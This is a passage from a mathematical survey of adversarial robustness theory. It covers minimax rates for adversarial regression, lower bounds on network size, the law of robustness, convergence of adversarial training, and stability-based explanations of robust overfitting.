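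For α ≥ 1, the attack adds δ² here but δ in the theorem of Shi and colleagues, because the two results measure error differently. Only an adversary who knows y can exploit the noise by always pushing the prediction away from y, which produces the term 2Lδ·E|ε| in the opening inequality.

Neither minimax rate contains the volume term n(4δ)^d, so that term comes from fitting every ball. On an evenly spaced grid with δ = n^(−1/d)/8, the cubes cover a share 2^(−d) of the input space for every n. The excess adversarial risk of any network with zero training loss then stays near or above σ²·2^(−d), however many examples there are. If a method instead averages over neighbouring labels, its excess adversarial risk tends to zero as n grows and δ shrinks.

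Liu and colleagues published bounds on excess adversarial risk in 2023. Peng and Yang point out that work of this kind lacks matching lower bounds, so the 2023 bounds don't establish which rate is best.

### An estimator that doesn't know the radius

A predictor can perform well on clean inputs and still miss the minimax rate. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* gives the example of a predictor that is badly wrong at about e^n evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 and accurate everywhere else. Those points have total length zero, so they don't affect the clean risk. But an adversary with a radius of only e^(−n) can reach one of them from any input.

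The paper's own estimator avoids such spikes. It divides the input space into cells and fits one polynomial per cell to the training examples within a certain distance of the cell's centre. This distance, called the bandwidth, is of the order of δ or n^(−1/(2α+d)), whichever is larger, and the cells are about as wide. The estimator reaches the minimax rate against every attack that moves inputs by at most δ.

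It has to know both δ and α, however. A second version chooses the bandwidth separately at each input, taking the largest one whose fit agrees with the fits at all smaller bandwidths to within the noise. It needs neither number, and its mean squared error under attack is of order

(n/log n)^(−2α/(2α+d)) + δ^(2·min(1, α)).

In the example with n = 10,000, the logarithm makes the first term about 4.4 times larger. It is an open question whether any adaptive method can avoid this loss. In the supremum norm there is no loss, because the minimax rate already includes the logarithm.

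It may seem odd that an estimator can defend against an attack without knowing its radius. The reason is the inequality

|f(x′) − m(x)| ≤ |f(x′) − m(x′)| + |m(x′) − m(x)|.

For any δ, the first term on the right is at most the clean error in the supremum norm, and the second term doesn't depend on the estimator. An estimator that is accurate everywhere is therefore close to the best possible defence, up to logarithms. For deep networks, the question is whether training can make them accurate everywhere, not only on average.

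### Adversarial training with corrected labels

Imaizumi (2023), in *Sup-norm convergence of deep neural network estimator for nonparametric regression*, shows that ordinary adversarial training can fail to recover m, the function giving the average label at each input. For some choice of m, noise and a fixed radius, the trained predictor's mean squared distance from m stays above a positive constant with probability at least ½, for every n ≥ 3 and every architecture. This happens because training compares f(x′), the prediction at a perturbed input, with yᵢ, whose average is m(xᵢ) rather than m(x′).

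The straight line with noise of ±0.5 is an example of this kind of bias. With unlimited data and δ = 0.01, adversarial training would produce the line with flattened ends, whose mean squared distance from m is about 0.0007.

Imaizumi's remedy is to move the label along with the input. A preliminary estimate Ŷ, for example an average over nearest neighbours, supplies a label for every point, and training minimises

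(1/n) Σᵢ max (Ŷ(x′) − f(x′))² over x′ in B(xᵢ).

Let ζ² be the expected squared error of Ŷ in the supremum norm. For large enough n, a network of width h and depth l that minimises this loss has an expected squared error in the supremum norm of at most a constant times

δ^(−d)·[(hl)²·log(hl)·log n/n + (hl)^(−4α/d) + δ^(−d)·ζ²].

The first term in the brackets is the cost of estimating a large network from n examples. The second is the error of approximating m with a network of limited size. If hl is of order n^(d/(4α+2d)), the two balance, and with a good preliminary estimate the bound is of order n^(−2α/(2α+d)) up to logarithms, which is optimal. (The paper states a different size, n^(2α/(2α+d)), which doesn't balance the terms and looks like a misprint.)

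A smaller radius δ makes this bound worse, the opposite of its effect on all the others. Here δ is used for training and stays fixed as n grows. If the network is wrong by some amount at one point, the adversary can reach that point from every input within δ of it. These inputs make up a share of the input space of order δ^d, so the error counts towards the adversarial loss with at least that weight. With d = 2 and δ = 0.1, the factor δ^(−d) is 100, and the preliminary estimate's error is multiplied by 10,000. In the dimension of images, at the usual attack radius, δ^(−d) is about 10^4619.

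The theorem gives only limited support for adversarial training, because it requires a preliminary estimate that already converges in the supremum norm at the optimal rate, and the network then learns to copy that estimate. The preliminary estimate has the same guarantee when used directly. Imaizumi does establish that a deep network can be accurate everywhere, which earlier theory for least-squares networks had not shown. By the inequality above, such a network also reaches Peng and Yang's rate under attack, up to logarithmic factors.

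*Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* leaves open whether ordinary adversarial training can be optimal. The straight-line example suggests that it is not, at least against an adversary who doesn't know the label. The flattened line has a mean squared error of about 0.00075 under such an attack, compared with 0.0001 for m itself, and the ratio of these errors grows as δ shrinks.

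## How large must the network be?

The bump network uses about 12dn parameters to fit the training balls. Its teacher, which determines the output away from those balls, also needs parameters, and no result so far bounds how many. If the classes are well separated but otherwise arbitrary, that number can grow exponentially with the input dimension d.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, compare the sizes necessary for training data and for new data. Let s be the class separation. About nd nonzero weights, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to classify every training ball correctly if δ < s/4. On new data, for any radius below s/2, some populations with this separation defeat every ReLU network with fewer than about

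(1/s)^((d−1)/6)

parameters. The adversarial error of such a network stays above a positive constant, whatever method produced its weights. This happens even for classes that a hyperplane separates, where a linear classifier makes no clean errors at all.

### Hiding the label

The proof takes K levels in each of the first d − 1 coordinates, where K is 1/s rounded down. This gives a grid of m = K^(d−1) points. Each point gets a label of −1 or +1, in any pattern. Its last coordinate is ½ + t if the label is +1 and ½ − t if it is −1, for some tiny t.

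Any two of these points are at least s apart in the ℓ∞ norm. The sign of x_d − ½ gives every label, so a linear classifier has clean risk 0. But if t is at most δ, the adversary can move any input onto the plane x_d = ½, where the last coordinate no longer determines the label. A network that resists this attack must classify every grid point correctly from the first d − 1 coordinates alone, so it has to memorise the pattern.

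If networks with p parameters can handle all 2^m patterns, they can label the m points on the plane in every possible way, so their VC dimension is at least m. The VC dimension is at most of order p², up to logarithms, so p must be at least about √m. Li and colleagues get only m^(1/6), because they first embed all networks with p weights in a single larger network with about p³ weights. This embedding is unnecessary. There are at most about (p + d)^(2p) ways to connect p weights, and treating each one separately barely changes the √m bound, so the exponent in the final bound can be (d − 1)/2 instead of (d − 1)/6.

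The theorem also covers networks that make some errors. Suppose all grid points are equally likely and we allow an adversarial error of up to 10%. Each labelling of the plane then meets this limit for at most 2^(0.47m) patterns, so the networks must still produce at least 2^(0.53m) different labellings. Li and colleagues count subsets of half the grid instead. The proof uses ReLUs only through the VC dimension, so the result extends to sigmoid networks and to any other model whose VC dimension grows polynomially with the number of parameters.

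For s = 0.2 and d = 10, the grid has m ≈ 2 million points, so m^(1/6) is about 11 and √m is about 1,400. The bound is therefore weak in low dimension. For d = 3,072 and the CIFAR-10 separation of 0.21, even m^(1/6) exceeds 10^300.

### Are real data this hard?

The counting argument shows that most patterns need a large network, but a small one can be enough for patterns with some structure. Suppose the labels alternate like the squares of a chessboard. A network can round each coordinate to the nearest level, add up the levels and check whether the sum is odd or even. For K = 5 and d = 10, this takes about 110 ReLUs, although the grid has 2 million points.

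As Li and colleagues stress, their bound holds for arbitrarily small radii, but the data change with the radius because t can't be larger than δ. If t is fixed and δ is smaller than t, the adversary can't reach the plane, and the linear classifier has adversarial risk 0 with only d + 1 parameters.

They also conjecture that adversarial accuracy drops on new data because practical networks lack expressive power, not because of the training algorithms. In their own example, though, a shortage of data does just as much harm. If the pattern is random, the sample contains no information about the labels of grid points outside it. Once the adversary has moved such a point onto the plane, any classifier is wrong about it half the time. The expected adversarial risk is therefore at least

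½(1 − n/m)

for every training method and every network size. With 50,000 examples from the grid of 2 million points, this is 0.49. Clean classification has no such problem, since Li and colleagues show that on the order of d/β² examples are enough to learn a linear classifier with clean risk β.

### Upper bounds, and data on a surface

An exponentially large network is always enough. Li and colleagues start from a classifier much like the distance-based one described earlier,

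[dist(x, N) − dist(x, P)]/[dist(x, N) + dist(x, P)].

When the adversary moves a positive input by δ, the function's value there is still at least 1 − 2δ/s. The function's Lipschitz constant is at most 2/s, so a network can approximate it closely enough using cells with sides of about s/2 − δ. Such a network has on the order of (s/2 − δ)^(−d) parameters, up to logarithmic factors. For s = 0.2, δ = 0.05 and d = 10, this is about 10^13, compared with a lower bound of about 1,400.

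Images have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels. Li and colleagues cite work that describes handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, with only about ten numbers. They therefore consider data on a k-dimensional manifold, a smooth surface inside the unit cube on which k coordinates are enough to specify a position locally. Under a further condition on the shape of the surface, the number of parameters falls to about

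(√d/(s/2 − δ))^(O(k·log d)).

Li and colleagues summarise this as exp(O(k)), which hides some large factors. For k = 10, d = 784, the MNIST separation of 0.737 and δ = 0.1, the full formula gives about 10^134 parameters if the hidden constants are 1. That is far fewer than the 10^448 for the full cube, but both networks are too large to build.

The adversary in this theorem can move an input only along the surface, whereas an attack on pixels will usually move it off the surface. A companion lower bound, of order (s√(d/k))^(−k/2), shows that the network's size must grow exponentially with k in the worst case. This bound exceeds 1 only if s is below √(k/d), which is 0.11 for the digits, so it doesn't restrict the network's size for data as well separated as MNIST.

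### Smooth label probabilities

Shi and colleagues arrive at much smaller networks by assuming that η(x), the probability of the label +1, varies smoothly. Their teacher only has to stay within 2ζ/3 of 2η − 1, where ζ is the least amount by which η differs from ½. If η has α bounded derivatives, a polynomial of degree α − 1 approximates it on a cube of side a with an error of order a^α. An error of order ζ allows a = ζ^(1/α), and the unit cube contains a^(−d) = ζ^(−d/α) cubes of this size. Treating d as a constant in the second term, Shi and colleagues give the number of nonzero parameters as

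ζ^(−d/α)·log(1/ζ) + n,

up to a constant factor. The logarithm is the cost of approximating products with ReLUs. The table shows the first factor for ζ = 0.1 and d = 10, along with the number of coefficients in each polynomial.

| Derivatives α | ζ^(−d/α) | Coefficients per polynomial | Total coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | 1 | 10 billion |
| 2 | 100,000 | 11 | 1.1 million |
| 5 | 100 | 1,001 | 100,000 |
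| 10 | 10 | 92,378 | 920,000 |

If we ignore constants, going from α = 1 to α = 10 reduces the count from ten billion to ten. But the constants matter, because with general polynomials, using ten derivatives takes more coefficients in total than using five.

Shi and colleagues conclude that a number of parameters proportional to n suffices if η is smooth enough. For n = 50,000 and ζ = 0.1, keeping ζ^(−d/α) below n requires η to have at least 3 bounded derivatives when d = 10 and at least 654 when d = 3,072.

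In regression, the corresponding count for a small adversarial risk is of order δ^(−d/(2α−2))·log(1/δ) + n. For d = 10 and δ = 0.01, the factor δ^(−d/(2α−2)) is ten billion at α = 2 and 100 at α = 6.

### Do the two results conflict?

Li and colleagues prove that exponentially many parameters are necessary in the worst case over all separated populations, while Shi and colleagues show that about n are enough when η is smooth. Shi and colleagues note that their network depends on the distribution of the data, but this doesn't explain the difference, because the lower bound of Li and colleagues holds even for a network chosen with full knowledge of the population.

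A scaling argument, which is in neither paper, shows how much the smoothness assumption excludes. Suppose the classes are only 2δ apart. Then η must rise from ½ − ζ to ½ + ζ within a distance of 2δ, which takes a slope of at least ζ/δ. If the classes alternate at this scale throughout the cube, as they can on a grid, the α-th derivatives of η are of order ζδ^(−α). Write B for their size. The error of the polynomial on a cube of side a is now of order B·a^α, and keeping it near ζ requires

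a = (ζ/B)^(1/α) = δ.

The number of cubes is therefore δ^(−d) for every α. With ζ = δ = 0.1, d = 10 and α = 10, B is a billion, and the count rises from ten back to ten billion.

The results also agree in the opposite case. If η has a slope of at most 1, the two classes must be at least 2ζ apart. For a separation of 2ζ and a small attack radius, the upper bound of Li and colleagues is of order ζ^(−d), which matches the count of Shi and colleagues for α = 1. The two papers measure distance in different norms, so the separation can differ between them by a factor of up to √d.

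In their theorem, Shi and colleagues define smoothness only on the set of possible inputs. If this set consists of separate pieces and η is constant on each, all of η's derivatives there are zero, even if the pieces form a grid with a random pattern of labels. Such data can still require an exponentially large network. The constant in their count must therefore depend on the shape of the set, or the theorem must also require the derivatives to stay bounded across the gaps.

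A small network suffices if η is smooth, but smoothness isn't necessary. On the chessboard, η changes as abruptly as on any other pattern, yet 110 ReLUs are enough.

### The law of robustness

The number of parameters also limits how smoothly a network can fit noisy labels. In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved a "universal law of robustness", which states that a smooth fit needs roughly nd parameters, d times as many as a fit that need not be smooth. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a self-contained proof with explicit constants.

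Consider regression with noise of variance σ², and suppose a network has a squared error of at most σ² − ω on its clean training sample, for some ω > 0. This is below the lowest clean risk, σ², so the network must have fitted some of the noise. The law then gives a lower bound on its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant C. Up to constants and logarithms,

C ≥ ω√(nd/p).

The law has three main assumptions:

- The training examples are independent, and the network has a single output.
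- The p parameters lie in a bounded set, and a small change in them changes the output only slightly at every input.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry. This means that a function with Lipschitz constant C differs from its mean by u or more with probability at most 2exp(−du²/(2cC²)), for some constant c. Gaussian inputs with variance 1/d in each coordinate, which have length about 1, satisfy this with c = 1.

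Isoperimetry makes smooth functions nearly constant in high dimension, since their values typically vary by only about C/√d. To get below the noise level, the network's outputs must correlate with the noise, with an average product of at least about ω/2. For one network fixed in advance, this average is typically of size C/√(nd), and it reaches ω/2 with probability roughly exp(−ω²nd/C²). As in the covering bounds, a list of about e^p networks, up to logarithms in the exponent, covers the class. Some network on the list can reach ω/2 only if p is at least of order ω²nd/C², and solving for C gives the law.

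For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. If we ignore constants and rescale images to length 1, a network with 10 million parameters that fits noise must have C ≥ 3.9ω. Peter's constants, which he hasn't tried to optimise, make the bound much weaker. For ω = 0.1 and 99% confidence, his theorem requires about three million examples. Even with only one parameter per example, it guarantees only C ≥ 0.0044 for d = 3,072. The law therefore shows how C scales, but not how large it is for a particular network.

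The law also doesn't guarantee that nd parameters are enough. Peter cites work from 2023 in which random-feature models stay fragile no matter how many parameters they have, while another kind of model becomes robust at about nd parameters.

Several papers relax the assumptions. Peter extends the law to inputs with heavier tails, mixtures of distributions, several outputs and certain dependent samples. He also reports that Shmalo, in a preprint from July 2026, proved the law up to a logarithmic factor for two-layer networks, including ReLU networks, with arbitrary weights and Gaussian inputs.

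Wu, Huang and Zhang removed the isoperimetry assumption in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). They proved that, for any distribution on a bounded set, fitting below the noise level requires a Lipschitz constant of at least order ω·n^(1/d), however large the network is. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so this factor barely raises the bound. For networks with bounded weights, they also proved a lower bound of order ω√(n/p), which is the original law without the factor of √d.

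### From steep functions to errors on new data

A large Lipschitz constant shows that a network is steep somewhere, not that an adversary will succeed at many inputs. *The Price of Robustness* (2026), by von Berg and colleagues, therefore replaces it with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. In Peter's summary of the result, if a finite class has N classifiers with log N ≥ n, any of them that fits its training labels has an average distance of at most order log N/(n√d). If we ignore constants, an average distance of order 1 on CIFAR-10 would need log N to be about 2.8 million. About 125,000 32-bit parameters are enough for a class of that size, far fewer than 154 million.

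Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between their law and robust generalisation a "fantastic" open problem. *Does Order Matter* takes it up for the squared loss and ℓ2 attacks. Its first result is a lower bound on the robust generalisation gap of a network that fits noise. An attack of radius δ changes the output by at most Cδ, so the adversarial loss on the sample is at most (√(σ² − ω) + Cδ)². The adversarial risk is at least σ², so

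A(f) − Â(f) ≥ σ² − (√(σ² − ω) + Cδ)².

With σ² = 0.25, a perfect fit, δ = 0.01 and C = 10, the gap is at least 0.24. Nearly all of this is label noise, as in the earlier classification example with 100 evenly spaced points, and the bound gets larger as C gets smaller, so the gap isn't evidence of fragility.

The paper then combines this with an upper bound on the gap. A large gap requires a large adversarial Rademacher complexity, which for functions with Lipschitz constant C is at most of order (1 + C)·n^(−1/d) in three or more dimensions. The authors conclude that C must be at least of order n^(1/d), the same order as without an attack.

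They also derive a "local" version for predictors whose squared adversarial loss averages at most r over the population. For large n, its bound on C depends on δ and levels off. With a perfect fit, it approaches σ/δ, which is 50 in the example. They take this to mean that the order of the Lipschitz bound changes when only predictors with small loss are considered.

That change seems to come from the proof. These predictors still fit the clean sample below the noise level, so the bound of Wu, Huang and Zhang applies to them at every δ and keeps growing with n. For large samples, the local bound is the weaker of the two. Restricting r doesn't help, because it affects only a term of order √(r/n), which is smaller than n^(−1/d) for large n in three or more dimensions.

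Neither version contains the number of parameters. According to the paper, that number would enter only through a further assumption such as isoperimetry, so the results don't determine whether a network with nd parameters generalises better under attack than one with n.

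## Does adversarial training find networks that generalise?

The bump network shows that zero adversarial training loss is possible, but its weights are set directly from the training data. Adversarial training instead starts from random weights. At each step, it searches each perturbation ball for a high-loss input, then moves the weights a short way down the gradient of the average loss at those inputs. The loss isn't convex in the weights and the attacked inputs change at every step, so it isn't obvious that training finds even a network that fits the training balls.

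### Wide networks that barely move

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved an early convergence result for deep ReLU networks. The proof uses the fact that a very wide network is almost linear in its weights near their starting values, so for a fixed set of attacked inputs, a convex loss of the output is almost convex in the weights. The attacked inputs change during training, and the proof handles this with a standard argument from online learning, the theory of minimising losses that an opponent picks one at a time.

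Let L_t(W) be the average loss at the inputs that the attack finds at step t, g_t its gradient at the current weights W_t, and W* any other weights. With step size a,

‖W_(t+1) − W*‖² = ‖W_t − W*‖² − 2a·g_t·(W_t − W*) + a²‖g_t‖².

If L_t is convex, then g_t·(W_t − W*) is at least L_t(W_t) − L_t(W*). Adding up T steps, with gradients no longer than G, gives

average of L_t(W_t) ≤ average of L_t(W*) + ‖W₀ − W*‖²/(2aT) + aG²/2.

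The attacked inputs lie in the perturbation balls, so L_t(W*) is at most the adversarial training loss Â(W*). The last two terms are small when the step size is small and training runs for many steps. At some step, the loss on the attacked inputs is therefore nearly as low as the adversarial training loss of the best network near the initialisation.

In the theorem of Gao and colleagues, "near" means that each trained matrix stays within M/√h of its starting value in Frobenius norm. After each step, the algorithm projects the weights back into this region. The first and last layers stay fixed, and all inputs, attacked or not, have length 1. To get within β of the best loss in the region, the width must be at least of order

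M⁹(l − 2)¹⁶/β⁷, and at least of order d².

For M = 1, l = 5 and β = 0.1, this is about 4 × 10¹⁴ units per layer if we ignore constants.

The guarantee covers only the attack used in training. If that attack never moves the inputs, the theorem still holds but is only a result about clean training. The best loss in the region may also be large. For two-layer networks with smooth activations, Gao and colleagues show that this loss is small for a suitable M if the functions that such networks approximate near their starting weights can fit every ball. In their worked example, which uses squared ReLUs, the width grows exponentially with d.

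### Polynomial width for separated data

Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed both the exponential width and the projection for two-layer ReLU networks under ℓ2 attack. Their network is

f(x) = Σᵣ vᵣ·max(0, wᵣ·x + bᵣ),

where r runs over the h hidden units and x has length 1. The starting entries of wᵣ and bᵣ are Gaussian with variance 1/h, the output weights vᵣ are ±h^(−1/3), and training changes only the wᵣ.

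Suppose no wᵣ moves further than M/h^(2/3). Each unit changes the output by at most M/h, but all h units together can change it by M. A ReLU can switch on or off only if its input started within M/h^(2/3) of zero. ReLU inputs typically have size h^(−1/2), so a fraction of roughly M/h^(1/6) of the units can switch. Each switch causes an error of at most M/h in the linear approximation, so the total error is of order M²/h^(1/6). For M = 10, an error of 0.01 requires about 10²⁴ units.

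An adversary can choose any input in a ball, so the approximation must hold at every input at once. Earlier proofs for clean training controlled the approximation at one input at a time, with a failure probability too large to extend to all inputs unless h is exponential in d. Zhang and colleagues show that the failure probability at one input is at most about exp(−h^(1/3)), which is small enough to cover a fine grid of inputs when h is polynomial in d.

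It remains to find a good W* near the start. Zhang and colleagues approximate the function

Σᵢ yᵢ·p(xᵢ·x),

where p is a polynomial that is close to 1 when x is in the ball around xᵢ and close to 0 when x is in any other training ball. For vectors of length 1, xᵢ·x = 1 − ‖xᵢ − x‖²/2. This is at least 1 − δ²/2 in the ball around xᵢ and at most 1 − (2q − δ)²/2 in the other balls, where q is the separation distance. The polynomial therefore has to fall from 1 to 0 over an interval of length

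[(2q − δ)² − δ²]/2 = 2q(q − δ).

A steeper fall requires a higher degree, which in turn requires larger weights. For a target loss β and γ = 4q(q − δ), the required width is polynomial in d and in (n/β)^(1/γ).

For random inputs of length 1 and δ = 1/20, γ is about 1.4, so the exponent 1/γ is only about 0.7. But if two training inputs are 0.2 apart, γ is 0.02. With n = 50,000 and β = 0.1, (n/β)^(1/γ) is then about 10^285. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from each of 500 CIFAR-10 images to its nearest neighbour and found that few of these distances were small. They suggest leaving the close pairs out of training and accepting errors on them.

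Both theorems concern only training loss. The one by Zhang and colleagues holds for arbitrary labels, including random ones, so it can't imply anything about new data. If some labels are wrong and the training attack is strong, the theorem implies that gradient descent fits the wrong label across the whole perturbation ball around each mislabelled example.

### A guarantee for new data

*On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023) proves that the adversarial risk of a trained two-layer ReLU network can approach the lowest possible value. The proof doesn't require separated classes or clean labels, but it assumes that the attack used in training always finds the worst point in the perturbation ball, which no known efficient algorithm can do.

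The network outputs a sum over h ReLUs, multiplied by c/√h, where the user picks the scale c. Training uses the logistic loss and stops once the weights have moved more than 2M from their starting values. The final network is the one with the lowest adversarial training loss up to that point.

The proof compares this network W with a reference network Z at a distance of at most M from the start. Let s bound the difference between A and Â for all networks in the region, and let o be the most by which Â(W) can exceed Â(Z). Apart from a factor close to 1,

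A(W) ≤ Â(W) + s ≤ Â(Z) + o + s ≤ A(Z) + o + 2s.

Up to logarithms, the two errors are

s ≈ cM(d + √(δh))/√n,

o ≈ M²/(aT) + cM^(4/3)·d^(1/3)/h^(1/6).

The first term of o comes from the online-learning argument, and the second comes from treating the network as linear. Li and Telgarsky then choose a Z that approximates the best continuous function, and prove that the adversarial logistic risk of continuous functions can get as close as we like to the lowest possible. Comparing W with Z instead of with zero loss matters because the lowest adversarial risk can be well above zero when balls of opposite classes overlap.

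Early stopping keeps s small, since s grows in proportion to how far the weights may move. It also keeps the network nearly linear. Li and Telgarsky expect their rule to stop training long before robust overfitting begins, so their theorem doesn't cover that phase or show that stopping is necessary.

The term √(δh/n) comes from the attack. Li and Telgarsky derive it by noticing that all networks in the region have nearly the same on-off pattern at a given attacked input, so one perturbation has similar effects on all of them. They can then cover the weights with a finite list, as in the Rademacher bounds. A cruder argument that assumes the worst case at every unit gives a term that grows in proportion to h and never shrinks with n. For a fixed δ, h must still grow more slowly than n for √(δh/n) to go to zero, which is the opposite of the usual over-parameterised setting.

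Li and Telgarsky show that A(W) converges to the lowest possible value as n grows if h = √n, T = n, a = n^(1/6) and c = n^(−1/6). For a fixed Z, the slowest term in the bound then shrinks like n^(−1/36), so halving it takes about 69 billion times as many examples. At the size of CIFAR-10, d/√n alone is 14. The theorem therefore describes the limit but gives no useful bound for a real data set.

It covers only shallow networks because two of its steps are specific to them. First, with one hidden layer, the gradient with respect to wᵣ depends on the input only through x itself and whether unit r is on, which makes the effect of a perturbation easy to track. Second, the construction of Z uses a theorem on infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. A proof for deep networks would need to replace both steps.

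The result concerns the logistic loss. As with the hinge loss, a network can come close to the lowest adversarial logistic risk and still have an adversarial error well above the lowest possible. Li and Telgarsky solve this by moving the threshold at which the prediction changes from −1 to +1. At the best threshold,

excess adversarial error ≤ 1.23·√(excess adversarial logistic risk).

In the earlier counterexample, the function takes only the values −1/k and 1/k. A threshold of −2/k therefore makes the classifier always output +1, which reduces its error from 1 to the optimal ½.

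*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) instead uses optimal transport to derive sample-size requirements for exact solutions of the adversarial training problem. These requirements do not cover the networks that gradient descent finds.

### Changing one example

Algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained network changes when one training example changes, applies to longer training runs. A training method is ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes the expected loss at every input by at most ε. The expected generalisation gap is then also at most ε. This is because training on the original sample and testing on a fresh example gives the same expected loss as swapping the fresh example for a training example and testing on the one removed. The expected gap is therefore the average change in the loss at a training example when a fresh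 one replaces it in the training set.

Stochastic gradient descent uses one random example per step. Suppose we run it with step size a on two samples of n examples that differ in one example, and the gradient's length is at most G. If the loss is convex and smooth in the weights and a is small enough, a step on a shared example never increases the distance between the two sets of weights. A step on the differing example, which has probability 1/n, increases it by at most 2aG. After T steps the expected distance is therefore at most 2aGT/n, and the generalisation gap is at most 2aG²T/n. Hardt and colleagues proved this for clean training in 2016.

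The first part of the argument fails for adversarial training. The gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient at the worst point, and two nearly equal sets of weights can have worst points on opposite sides of the ball, up to 2δ apart. If the gradient changes by at most J per unit of distance in the input, the two gradients can differ by up to an extra 2Jδ, so even a step on a shared example can push the weights apart by up to 2aJδ.

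A linear model with a single weight w is enough to show this. For the loss −wx′ and the input x, the worst-case loss is

−wx + δ|w|,

whose slope jumps by 2δ at w = 0. Take a = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, and let the two runs be at w = 0.001 and w = −0.001. If both use the same example, the first moves down by 0.01 and the second up by 0.01, apart from a shift that they share. They cross, and the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.018.

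Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, add up these effects over T steps. For losses that are convex in the weights, they obtain

expected robust generalisation gap ≤ 2aGT·(Jδ + G/n).

The term with δ doesn't shrink as n grows. With G = J = 1, δ = 8/255, n = 50,000 and a = 0.01, it is about 1,600 times as large as the other term. The bound reaches 1 after about 1,600 steps, or 3% of one pass through the data. Without the attack, the bound would take 2.5 million steps, or 50 passes, to reach 1.

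### From stability to robust overfitting

Longer training also lowers the training loss. With D now the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, Xiao and colleagues combine the two effects into a bound on the excess risk:

2aGT·(Jδ + G/n) + D²/(aT) + aG².

As T grows, this first falls and then rises, as the adversarial test error does in robust overfitting. With the same numbers and D = 1, it reaches its minimum of 0.51 after about 400 steps. With δ = 0, it reaches its minimum of 0.02 after about 16,000 steps. The bound therefore supports early stopping. Averaging the weights over the run, which practitioners also do, halves the stability term.

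The resemblance to robust overfitting is suggestive, but an upper bound can rise while the error itself falls. Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For some convex losses, the two runs end up at least of order

Jδ·a√T + GaT/n

apart. This shows that the radius term isn't just a weakness of the proof, though √T is much smaller than T for long runs. The lower bound is on the distance between the weights, however, and networks with different weights can have the same risk.

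Two papers from 2021 had obtained bounds that don't depend on the attack radius δ. Farnia and Ozdaglar assumed that the loss is strongly concave in the input, which makes the worst-case input change smoothly with the weights and leaves only a term of order aT/n. This assumption fails for ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear in their input. Xing and colleagues used a bound of order a√T + aT/n, which holds for any non-smooth convex loss. This bound stays the same as δ tends to zero, so it doesn't explain why networks generalise worse under stronger attacks.

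*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) replaces the worst case over samples with an average. Its bounds depend on the data distribution, grow with δ, and cover clean training when δ = 0. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restates the 2022 analysis for the usual classification loss on probabilities. In this version, part of the extra term remains at δ = 0 and doesn't shrink with n, so the bound no longer separates adversarial training from clean training.

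*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) extends the convex bound to K computers that each hold N examples. After each gradient step on its own attacked data, every computer averages its weights with those of its neighbours, which is the "diffusion" in the title. The bound is the same with KN in place of n, so the extra data reduces the sample term but not the radius term.

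The experiment used logistic regression on ten computers with ten examples each, in 200 dimensions. The gap grew with δ and T, as predicted. It was smaller when all the computers were connected than when they were isolated, although the bound has no term for the connections. In this model, the worst perturbation has length δ and points along the weight vector w, towards the wrong class. It changes abruptly only when w is close to zero, so the mechanism behind the radius term is mostly absent elsewhere, and the measured growth with δ may have another cause.

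### Removing the radius term

If the trouble comes from the jumps in the gradient, a different algorithm may avoid it. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, keep a second set of weights u and minimise

Â(w) + (p/2)·‖w − u‖²

over w. They then move u part of the way towards the solution w and repeat. The best w and u overall still minimise Â, so the added term doesn't change the goal.

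For a convex loss, the added term makes the inner problem strongly convex, so its slope rises at a rate of at least p in every direction. Replacing one example changes the slope of Â by at most 2G/n, so the inner solution w moves by at most 2G/(np), however abruptly the gradient jumps. The outer problem is smooth and convex, and its steps move two runs apart only through this change in w. After T outer steps of size a, the runs are at most 2aGT/n apart, the same bound as in clean training, with no radius term. The inner solution has to be accurate to order 1/(pn).

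An older method that smooths the loss of each example separately is also stable for convex losses, but it takes on the order of n^4.5 steps, compared with n² for the new algorithm. For n = 50,000, that is about 10²¹ steps compared with 2.5 billion. The older method would also have to keep a separate network in memory for every example.

The 2024 theorem also covers weakly convex losses, which become convex after we add a large enough multiple of ‖w‖². If the clean loss is smooth in the weights, its curvature has a lower limit, and the worst-case loss over a ball keeps that limit. The bound is then of order T^κ/n for some κ < 1.

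On CIFAR-10, the algorithm raised a wide residual network's test accuracy against AutoAttack from 50.8% to 51.7%. With the TRADES loss, which penalises changes in the output under attack, accuracy rose from 51.9% to 55.2%. Adding extra images with machine-made labels raised accuracy by about 7.5 points, with or without the algorithm. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the radius term and the sample term are separate problems with separate remedies. But they note that plain weight averaging, which has no such stability guarantee, achieves comparable accuracy. The results therefore don't show that stability caused the gains.

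### What ReLU networks lack

None of these stability theorems applies directly to a deep ReLU network. Even for a single unit max(0, w) with hinge loss and label +1, the loss near w = 0 is 1 − max(0, w), whose slope drops from 0 to −1 as w passes zero. So the loss is neither convex nor smooth in w. It isn't weakly convex either, because adding a multiple of w² doesn't remove the drop in slope.

Xiao and colleagues (2022) defend the smoothness assumption by citing proofs that over-parameterised ReLU networks are nearly smooth. This may be reasonable close to the starting weights, but robust overfitting appears late in training. The gradient jump in this example is also present at δ = 0. If such jumps were enough to cause overfitting, clean training of ReLU networks should lead to it too, and it rarely does.

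By contrast, the convergence results of Gao and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Li and Telgarsky all apply to ReLUs without smoothing them, but only for networks that stay near their starting weights.

### Right on clean inputs, wrong under attack

Adversarially trained networks typically classify new clean inputs well even when they fail on attacked ones. A theory of robust overfitting should explain why training finds such a network.

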